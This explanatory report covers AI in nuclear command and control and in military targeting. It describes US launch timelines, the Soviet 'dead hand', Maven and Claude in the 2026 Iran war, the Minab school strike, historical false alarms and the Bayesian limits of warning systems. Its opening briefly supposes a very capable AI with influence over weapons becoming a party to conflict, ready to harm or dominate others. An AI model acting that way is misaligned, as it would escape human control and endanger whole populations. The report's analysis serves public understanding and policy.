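# Advanced AI with access to nuclear and other advanced weapons, and the risk of human-like aggression

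## How is a nuclear launch decided, and where could AI enter?

A state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures it uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. Each of the nine nuclear-armed states has such a system. Artificial intelligence (AI) software that sorts warnings or proposes responses could make a mistaken launch more or less likely. A very capable AI system with influence over nuclear or other advanced weapons could also become a party to a conflict instead of a tool in one, which would be most dangerous if it had the human readiness to harm or dominate others. How serious either danger is depends on who must act to launch a weapon, in what order, and how much time they have.

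The United States is the usual example because it has released more about its procedures than any other nuclear power, as the historian Wellerstein observed in *NC3 Decision Making* (2019). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that the US nuclear command system has 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of sustaining and modernising them at $154 billion over ten years.

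### From warning to launch

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. The National Security Council wrote this rule down in 1948 and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study of launch authority. The president does not have to consult anyone first, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an unlawful order, but the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

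Much of a nuclear launch decision is made years before any launch. The president sets out in written guidance what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. Military planners then select targets and match weapons to them by yield, range and accuracy, and lawyers review the plans. The result is a short menu of strike options in a "black book", which a military aide carries in a briefcase (the "football") wherever the president goes. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces, updates the options continually. Knight-Boyle reports that it can also build a new option during a crisis, but only a small one. A new plan for hundreds of weapons would take too long.

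A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, divided this time into steps. Within a minute of launch, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket plume and send the data to warning crews at STRATCOM, the Pentagon and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command. By minute four, the crews must report no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear attack on North America is under way. If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president between minutes four and nine and dial in whichever advisers they can reach. The STRATCOM commander then has about a minute to describe the threat, the options and their consequences, mainly the number of civilian deaths in Russia, and to recommend a response.

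Ground radars do not detect the missiles until minutes ten to fifteen. US practice is to check a warning against two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, such as infrared and radar. But the president deliberates from minute ten to minute seventeen, so some of that time may pass before the radars confirm the warning.

If the president decides to strike, an officer in the Pentagon war room asks for a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock the weapons. War room staff then write a launch order of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. They transmit it by about minute 20. Missile crews check the order against codes in their safes and set the targets. The first land-based missiles leave their silos at minute 22. Five crews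 of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and any two crews can launch them with their keys, so the launch would go ahead even if the other three refused. Nobody can recall a missile in flight. Russian warheads land from minute 27, and US submarines begin to fire some ten minutes later.

The seven minutes for deliberation is one of several estimates. Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who allow fewer than ten, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, allows at most twelve. The estimates seem to differ because they allow different amounts of time for checking the warning and launching the missiles. A missile fired from a submarine close to the US coast would arrive in only about 15 minutes. In Blair's timeline, the steps before the president deliberates and those between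 the decision and the first launch already take 15 minutes, so the president would have no time to deliberate unless everyone moved faster.

### Always, never, and launch under attack

The system has to meet two conflicting demands. The weapons must always work when the president gives the order, even after a devastating first strike, because an adversary who thought otherwise would have a reason to strike early. They must also never work by accident or on anybody else's order. The political scientist Feaver (2017) called this the always/never dilemma in his testimony to the US Senate, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*. Robust communications and constant training help ensure that the weapons work when ordered, while coded locks and sensors that keep a dropped warhead inert help prevent unauthorized or accidental use.

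There tends to be a trade-off between ensuring that nuclear weapons can be used when needed and preventing their mistaken or unauthorised use. During the Cold War, US presidents gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, so that an attack on Washington could not prevent a response. That raised the risk that a confused or disobedient officer would fire, and later presidents took the authority back. The last such grant, which covered low-yield weapons for the defence of US and Canadian territory, appears to have ended in 1992.

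The deadline is so short because of launch under attack, which means firing one's own missiles after warning of an incoming strike and before the warheads land. As many as 400 US missiles stand in fixed silos, and a president who waits may lose them, along with the means of sending any order. Submarines at sea can wait for months. The deadline therefore comes from the vulnerability of the silos and the command network rather than from deterrence as such, which is why Blair, in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, wanted to abolish the silo missiles. He described how checklists, rehearsals and the expectations of everyone on the call push the president towards a quick yes, which officers call "jamming" the president. In some situations, he wrote, the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds and the time to decide to six minutes or less. A Carter-era critique published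 by the National Security Archive (2019) granted that a president could decide on retaliation within minutes, but held that policy should not require it.

Defenders of the option reply that the president is free to wait, that nobody would now read an ambiguous warning as an all-out Russian attack, and that having both a prompt and a delayed response strengthens deterrence. The rules do allow the president to wait. Blair's complaint was about habit. By his account, the military kept rehearsing the fast response in exercises even after President Obama had told the Pentagon to rely on it less.

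### Other states and the Soviet dead hand

Launch authority varies among the other nuclear states. In France the president alone can order a launch, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017). Pakistan requires consensus in a council, and India has a council too. In Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff all have access to the codes, though outsiders do not know whether all three must take part. British defence officials who judged an order wrongful could appeal to the monarch. Wellerstein is more sceptical about these differences and writes that authority appears to rest with a single head of state in practically every nuclear state. The arguments for that arrangement are that one person can decide faster and that an adversary could defeat a committee by killing one of its members.

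The authority to order a launch is also separate from the ability to carry one out. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) point out in *The Finger on the Button* that in most if not all nuclear states, the leader has the authority and people much further down the chain of command have the ability. An AI system could in principle acquire either.

Every such state has to plan for the death of its leader. North Korea's revised constitution, which became public in May 2026, gives Kim Jong Un command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate their use to a nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) links this to South Korean plans to strike the North's leadership. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* quoted a provision under which a strike follows "automatically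 and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system, though "automatically" need not mean that a machine launches it. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) interprets the constitutional change as making public wartime delegation plans that had probably existed for years.

The Soviet Union automated part of the launch process. Its Perimeter system, known as the "dead hand", was meant to ensure retaliation after an attack had killed the leaders or cut them off. It came into service in 1985, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*. It did not run unattended in peacetime. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, learned from people who had designed and operated it that the general staff would activate it in a crisis by sending a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles.

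IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describes the series of tests Perimeter ran from then on. Seismic, light and pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected any, the system checked its links to the general staff. If the links worked, and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, it shut down, since someone with authority was presumably still alive. If the links were down, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker. Command rockets would then fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order, and the nuclear missiles would launch without any action by their crews.

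Accounts differ on what the people in the bunker did. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team carried out certain mechanical procedures and that everything else was automatic. In the later account in IEEE Spectrum, the duty officer, who might be 25 years old and fresh from the academy, had to decide whether to press the button. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Wired interviews in which two Russians who knew the system disputed its doomsday reputation. They said it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, since a leader who was sure of retaliation had no need to fire on an uncertain warning. If they were right, Perimeter was an alternative to launch under attack, and it gave the leader time by assigning part of the task to a machine.

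### Human control and the kinds of AI

A human is "in the loop" when a weapon cannot act until a person has chosen and authorised the action, as in the US chain. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A US system of this second kind would launch at minute 22 unless the president intervened, and a fully automated one would launch whatever the president did. In Blair's account, Perimeter required a human decision only at activation. The later account adds a second human decision in the bunker.

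AI can affect a launch decision even with a human in the loop. Sethi (2026) points out that AI is already used in systems that feed nuclear command, such as intelligence gathering, data processing and target identification, even where a person makes the final decision. Software that sorts information or proposes options in this way is called decision support.

"AI" is itself a loose word. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) traces automation and AI in nuclear forces back for decades, and most of the early systems were of the simplest sort, fixed-rule automation, in which a machine follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance. Perimeter's tests are an example. In machine learning, the system instead derives its own rules from examples, say from many recordings of rocket plumes and of sunlight on cloud.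 A language model is a machine-learning system trained on large amounts of text, and it produces text, plans and decisions in reply to instructions. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools and accounts, often with a language model at its core. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, a much wider sense.)

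*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) describes possible uses for AI in early warning, intelligence, command networks, delivery systems, and conventional weapons that could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. AI could enter the launch chain itself at eight main points. The minutes in the table follow Blair's timeline.

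| Point of entry | When it matters | Work that software could do | Kinds of AI that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Minutes 0–4 | Tell a missile's heat plume from other sources | Fixed rules, machine learning |
| Fusion of data | Minutes 1–15 | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one assessment | Machine learning, language models |
| Forecasting | Days or weeks before, and throughout a crisis | Estimate whether an adversary is preparing to attack | Machine learning, language models |
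| Planning of options | Years before, and minutes 9–17 | Draft strike plans, compare their consequences, summarise them for the president | Language models, agents |
| Targeting | Years before, and minutes 20–22 | Find mobile launchers, match weapons to targets | Machine learning, agents |
| Communications | Minutes 1–22 | Keep links open, reroute messages, check codes | Fixed rules, agents |
| Cyber defence | All the time | Find intruders and repair weak points in the network | Machine learning, agents |
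| Launch authority | Minutes 10–17 | Choose whether to fire | Any, from fixed rules upward |

A superintelligent system could by definition do the work in every row. Cyber defence is likely to become more important with or without one. The old US network had little exposure to hackers because it stayed off the internet, and Knight-Boyle expects modernisation to end that protection.

Only the last row takes the launch order away from the president. The others still influence it, because at minute ten the president knows little beyond what the warning crews and their software have reported, and will probably choose from options that other people wrote. Automating the order doesn't require advanced AI. Feaver told the Senate that a launch sequence without people had been technically possible for decades, and that every generation of strategic leaders had thought it foolhardy. Proposals for a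 new dead hand have appeared since. He said that people add risks to the chain but can also help reduce them.

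## How far has AI already entered nuclear and other military systems?

Most of the official evidence on AI in US nuclear forces concerns plans and intentions. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands STRATCOM, called AI and machine learning integral to its mission in his March 2026 posture statement to Congress. STRATCOM is also responsible for global strike and does a lot of planning, so AI could be integral to its mission without being part of the launch chain. In an August speech covered in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, Correll said that AI was already present in conflict. He was mainly concerned that adversaries might use AI to speed up their cyberattacks and targeting, leaving US commanders less time to decide.

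In June 2026, however, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts who had written about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, behind planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Their only nuclear example of continuing progress was the cyber defence of NC3. Their judgement doesn't contradict Correll's, since AI for nuclear operations can matter a great deal to one command and still be a low priority for the department as a whole.

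### Early warning and decision support

Early warning is already partly automated. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that software in existing US systems detects and tracks possible missile launches, and human operators interpret the results. Newer projects would use machine learning for more of this work. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, has since announced plans for software that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence to search for connections that analysts might miss.

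These projects are still in development, so they don't show that machine learning now contributes to the assessment that warning crews must give by minute four of an attack. Plans for AI in missile defence don't establish current use either. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, says missile tracking and interceptors must be integrated with AI to cope with faster and more manoeuvrable threats. It awarded 20 agreements to 12 companies in late 2025 and early 2026 for space-based interceptors, and plans to demonstrate a capability by 2028.

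Two former officials described the policy behind such projects in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, called it "profoundly wrong" to demand that AI stay out of NC3 altogether. He expects AI to bring large benefits for detection and early warning, and wants only the decision to use nuclear weapons reserved for the president. Pranay Vaddi, who directed arms control policy at the National Security Council, said that Congress had encouraged using machine learning to combine sensor data and intelligence, and had also told the Pentagon not to add risks to its strategic forces.

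Vaddi described AI as "slowly crawling into the nuclear decision support space". He could imagine a language model that combines intelligence a few minutes faster than people can, or one that advises a president during a nuclear war on which targets other weapons have already destroyed. He did not say that anyone had deployed either one. He added that no US nuclear delivery system can currently act autonomously once the president has approved a strike.

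### Connecting nuclear and conventional networks

AI could also reach nuclear command indirectly, through a network built for conventional war. Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the armed services, so that information one service collects can guide another's decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes its three parts as "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI belongs mainly to "make sense", where software organises and analyses incoming information with increasing speed and autonomy. The fourth of the five lines of effort in the 2022 JADC2 strategy is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

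Suppose a satellite records unusual activity at a missile base. AI software on the conventional forces' network combines the images with intercepted messages and classifies the activity as preparation for a launch. If nuclear commanders use the same network, they may receive that classification along with the images, or instead of them. AI would then have influenced a nuclear decision even though nobody had installed it in the launch chain. A shared network could give commanders more complete information and more routes for their messages. But it would also increase entanglement, the sharing of equipment between nuclear and conventional forces, which means that an attack on one can also threaten the other.

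The intention to connect the two is official, but how much of the connection exists is not public. Progress on the wider network is also hard to judge. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investments in the version of JADC2 that includes allies, and to measure progress.

### Action before a launch

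"Left of launch" operations target missiles before they are fired. The name refers to a timeline on which everything before the launch lies to its left. These operations can include cyberattacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers and their facilities.

*The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a June 2026 investigation in The New Republic, traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo by the heads of the US Army and Navy, who wanted missile defence that was cheaper and easier to sustain. The magazine credits the tactic with setting back North Korean missile tests under President Obama. In 2019, the first Trump administration's missile defence review included attacks on an enemy's missiles as part of missile defence, along with interceptors and the hardening of likely targets. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this amounted to a first-strike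 capability, and expected Russia and China to reject the American description of it as defensive.

To stop a missile on the ground, a military has to find the launcher, judge whether its crew is about to fire, and act before they do. AI can help find launchers, which move and hide, by searching large numbers of images. Judging whether a crew is about to fire means predicting human intentions, and for this The New Republic points to Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. A trade publication reported in 2024 that Rhombus tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. The New Republic inferred from contracts, government documents and commanders' statements that the kind of AI-assisted intelligence used against Iran was coming to the nuclear arsenal, and that it could make pre-emptive strikes on nuclear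 forces easier to order.

The contract is a matter of record, but its use in left-of-launch operations is the magazine's inference. The client may only want earlier warning of tests. The published accuracy figures also do not show how far a commander could trust the system. Rhombus's system made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78%, were accurate. That figure means little unless we know what the system was asked to predict, because a program that forecast "no launch today" for North Korea every morning would be right more often. Anyone considering a pre-emptive strike would need to know how often the system is right when it predicts an attack.

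Rhombus officials have argued that their forecasts can also prevent escalation. They said the system helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that Pakistani bases were not making nuclear preparations, although observers could have mistaken their activity for that. This is the company's own account, though the mechanism is plausible. Retired Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, is more worried about the wide use of AI to find and continuously watch other states' nuclear forces, which he called especially destabilising. A government that expects to lose its missiles on the ground has a reason to fire them earlier, as with the US silos and launch under attack.

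### Maven in the 2026 Iran war

The public record of AI in conventional war is much fuller. The main case is the US-Israeli war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, which the US military called Operation Epic Fury. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that senior US officials said they relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven is a decision-support program that combines data from many sources. The Pentagon started it in 2017, at first to sift drone and satellite footage. According to Democracy Now!, Google, an early partner, left after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a letter of protest, and the data company Palantir took over.

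By 2026 Maven also worked with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Accounts of what Claude did vary. The New York Times (2026) reported that it helped intelligence officers identify points of interest but did not create targets directly. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles. The Decoder reported that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since "identifying a point of interest" and "suggesting a target" could describe the same output at different stages of review.

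Hours before the first strikes, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude because of a dispute with Anthropic. The military used it anyway. Claude, a commercial language model, had become part of the targeting system, and Olson wrote that replacing it would take months.

Near the end of the US targeting process, planners turn a database of targets into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders for air units. Defense One (2026) describes Maven as compressing at least some stages of the process. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI could do hours or days of his planners' work in seconds. Pentagon policy still required people to select every target.

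Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds or less. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target, because many teams work at once and planners can prepare a target list long before a war. It also doesn't show how accurate the strikes were. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, cautions that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

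### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Other counts exceed 170. The school shared a block with Revolutionary Guard navy buildings, which Just Security describes as a lawful military target. The school building had once been part of that base, but according to the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, a fence built between 2013 and 2016 separated the two.

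Reports broadly agree that the US military was working from outdated information, but they disagree about why nobody corrected it and whether AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was probably a common human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. People who spoke to Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed humans. A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which drew on interviews with more than a dozen people, pointed to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

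Later reports described how the error could have gone uncorrected. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, wrote that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the analyst's note never reached the targeting system because the military's databases did not exchange information. Better software might have helped in that case. In July, however, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report in which three sources said that the platform for developing targets contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officers had ignored them for "expediency".

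Bloomberg's report in October gave AI a larger part, listing over-reliance on AI among the causes that Pentagon investigators had found, alongside flawed intelligence and old imagery. It also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired General David Petraeus, who had no stated role in the inquiry, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

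These accounts could all be true. Someone may have left an outdated entry in a database, Maven may have turned it into a recommendation, and officers may have approved it without checking it again. In that case, the officials who spoke in March were describing where the false information came from, and Bloomberg's sources were describing why no one challenged it. Possible reasons include haste and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output. Defense One concluded from the strike that Maven lets the targeting process move faster than people can check it.

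To judge how much AI contributed, investigators would have to establish whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. That depends on how long anyone examined this target, whether Maven displayed the age of the information, and whether officers checked less than they would have without the software. None of this is public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the government had not directly accepted blame or released formal findings. In October, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months, while sources said there were plans to withhold it until after the November elections. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November.

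The companies have said little more. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. If Petraeus is right about the final decision, a person made the required choice and still did not prevent the error.

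### Chatbots in ordinary intelligence work

In spring 2026, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false report that it carried components for nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN's original story relied on four anonymous sources.

Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that an analyst with Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed troops prepared to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials found the mistake only shortly before the planned operation,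 when they examined the underlying information.

Nobody has disclosed what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The Pentagon has not commented. One of CNN's sources said the episode had "almost started a war", but that was a personal judgement, and boarding a ship does not necessarily lead to war. The error spread through a standard report, which can look equally authoritative whether an analyst or a chatbot identified the cargo, so each person who received it had less reason to check the original evidence.

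Such uses are now routine. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to give the department's three million personnel leading AI models at every classification level. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* reported that more than 1.3 million people had used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months. Military organisations differ in which tools they use and how they check the output. Even if Scharre and Depp are right that nuclear operations are a low priority for AI at the Pentagon, the intelligence that reaches nuclear commanders may increasingly come from analysts who work with chatbots.

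### Russia, China and the other nuclear states

The United States looks furthest ahead partly because it publishes the most. Vaddi called the way each country integrates AI into its military "obviously a well-kept secret". When other states don't publish contracts or budget documents and their officials don't speak in public, outsiders mostly have to infer what those states are doing from their weapons and doctrines.

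Russia has the best-known automated system, Perimeter, which some Russians have described as a restraint on their leaders. McGuire, a former US official, said that only one country had an automated system for nuclear decisions. He thinks Moscow automated retaliation because it did not trust its own people to carry out the order. He considers the US military more professional and expects its officers to obey, so he thinks Washington would gain little from a similar system.

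Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead over very long distances. It has to navigate without a crew, in conditions where communication is difficult. McGuire said that the United States had raised concerns about accidental use and escalation. However, autonomous navigation does not imply that the drone's software could choose a target or start an attack on its own.

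China's clearest public position is its November 2024 statement with the United States that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments in 2022. These statements cover only the final decision and leave open how much AI each state uses in warning, intelligence or planning. Even less is publicly known about AI use in India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

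A state's nuclear doctrine gives some indication of where it would want AI first. US strategy includes threatening an adversary's nuclear forces, so Vaddi expected small gains in accuracy or speed to appeal more to Washington than to some other nuclear powers. He gave the example of a mobile launcher hidden in a forest, which might take two or three nuclear weapons to destroy if the intelligence on its position were old. A conventional drone already circling nearby might destroy it instead. A state that fears losing its launchers or leaders in this way has more reason to automate retaliation. The publicly known US and Russian programmes fit this pattern, but two countries are a small sample, and the secret programmes may look different.

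## How could AI make nuclear warning and decision fail?

Missile warning systems gave false alarms long before they used machine learning. Sensors registered natural phenomena as missiles, and computers sent test data and random errors to the officers who judged the warnings. In the known cases, someone noticed the mistake in time. AI could make such errors rarer, but even without hostile aims, it could also introduce new ones and make them harder to notice.

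### False alarms before machine learning

The United States opened the first site of its missile warning radar network at Thule, Greenland, on 30 September 1960. Five days later, the radar picked up echoes from the rising moon. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that NORAD received a warning of a massive Soviet attack with a stated certainty of 99.9%. But the system had not predicted where any missiles would land. NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, treated the alarm as false, as Wainstein records in *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a declassified official history. Wright notes that some accounts describe calm checking and others a sense of panic. Engineers later added a filter for echoes from the moon.

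The alarm of 9 November 1979 looked more convincing. NORAD's screens showed a mass attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, and the same information appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. The attack was a test scenario that had got into the live display. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) calls the "wrong tape" version a distortion. By its account, software for testing NORAD's computers somehow transferred a simulated attack to the live display, and nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

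The officers on duty had information that contradicted the display, because the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. Some of this data went straight to SAC and the Pentagon, where officers noticed the contradiction within a minute and concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real. These times come from Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, tension with Moscow was also low enough to make people sceptical from the start. Ten fighters had already taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without the president. Robert Gates, who had worked on the National Security Council staff, later wrote that national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was a minute away from calling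 Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing.

In June 1980 a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents caused a false warning of a missile attack. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message reporting zero missiles, to check that the lines worked. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos, so the message reported first 2 missiles and then 200. SAC bomber crews started their engines. But *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate investigation (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), found that the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD could not see what its equipment was sending to the other command posts.

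The best-known Soviet case came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker near Moscow where staff checked warnings from a new satellite system. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds above a missile field in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. Petrov judged the alarm to be false because he expected the United States to start a war only with a massive attack, not five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

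Petrov, whom opponents of AI in nuclear decisions often cite as the man who prevented a war, was responsible for validating warnings, not launching missiles. His superiors might also have recognised the error. His reasoning assumed that a US first strike would involve many missiles. If the United States had planned to open with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack.

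### How much does an alarm prove?

Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear attack is expected once in 10,000 years, and that a warning system detects 99.9% of attacks and gives one false alarm per 100,000 days. Ten thousand years is about 3.65 million days, so the system would give about 36 false alarms for every real attack. Only about 2.7% of alarms would be real, even though the system seems almost perfect.

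Now suppose that in a crisis the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 per day. In 100,000 such days there would be 100 attacks and one false alarm, so about 99% of alarms would be real. With the same sensors and software, an alarm is more likely to be real only because an attack was more likely to begin with.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* is the share of attacks that the system detects, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. The table uses a *d* of 99.9%.

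| Situation | Chance of attack | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 per 100,000 days | 2.7% |
| Peace, better software | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 per million days | 21% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 per day | 1 per 100,000 days | 99% |
| Crisis, more false alarms | 1 in 1,000 per day | 1 per 1,000 days | 50% |
| Crisis, many more false alarms | 1 in 1,000 per day | 1 per 100 days | 9% |

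Accuracy alone therefore can't settle whether a warning is real. Someone also has to estimate how likely an attack was beforehand, which is mostly a judgement about what the adversary wants and fears. A leader who wrongly believes that an attack is imminent will treat an alarm with a 2.7% chance of being real as if it had a 99% chance, however good the sensors are. The 99.9% certainty reported from Thule calls for the same caution, because a radar signal can closely match the expected pattern of an attack and still be far more likely to have another cause.

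The assumed false-alarm rate is also generous. Hart and Goldwater counted four false alarms in 1979 and 1980 that were serious enough for a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. That is roughly one every five months, and if real attacks came once in 10,000 years, fewer than one such alarm in 20,000 would be real. Below that level, officers held 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate possible threats to North America, and another 1,544 routine ones. But the people and procedures after the first alarm removed nearly all the errors, and none of these alarms led to the next step, a missile attack conference that includes the president.

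A crisis may raise the false-alarm rate as well as the chance of attack. One of the four serious alarms came from a real launch. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles as part of troop training, and one seemed at first to be heading somewhere threatening. In a crisis, both sides are likely to hold more exercises and move more weapons. They may also jam each other's sensors, or make their own more sensitive to avoid missing an attack. Hart and Goldwater described the balance between missing launches and overloading the system with irrelevant signals as a continuing problem. If a crisis made false alarms 100 times as frequent, an alarm in the example would be real only half the time.

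### Learning about attacks that have never happened

Machine learning depends on examples, and there are none of a large nuclear missile attack. Developers do have recordings of missile tests, space launches and natural phenomena. Forden and colleagues report that by 2000 Russia had gathered more than 15 years of data on the natural phenomena its satellites encountered. Such data can help software distinguish a rocket from sunlight on a cloud. They are less useful for deciding whether a launch is part of an attack, because that requires understanding the political and military context, as Agahi points out.

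Developers must rely on simulations for examples of attacks, and these contain their makers' assumptions about how an enemy would behave. A model trained on them might miss a real attack that followed an unexpected plan. It might also have rated the 1979 false alarm as almost certainly real, because that alarm also came from a simulated attack.

Warning systems are also hard to test because attacks are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a system gives no more than one false alarm per 100,000 days, testers would have to watch it for about 300,000 days, or 820 years, without a false alarm. Running the software on old recordings would be faster, but these contain only conditions that have already occurred.

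New conditions caused two of the historical alarms. The Thule radar had been in service for five days when it encountered the moon, and the Soviet Union had put its satellites into service the same year that they misled Petrov's centre. Wright's main conclusion from Thule was that the error came from a problem nobody had considered during design. A machine-learning system can fail in the same way when its inputs differ from its training data, and the result may look more convincing than the random twos of 1980. AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false outputs, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?*

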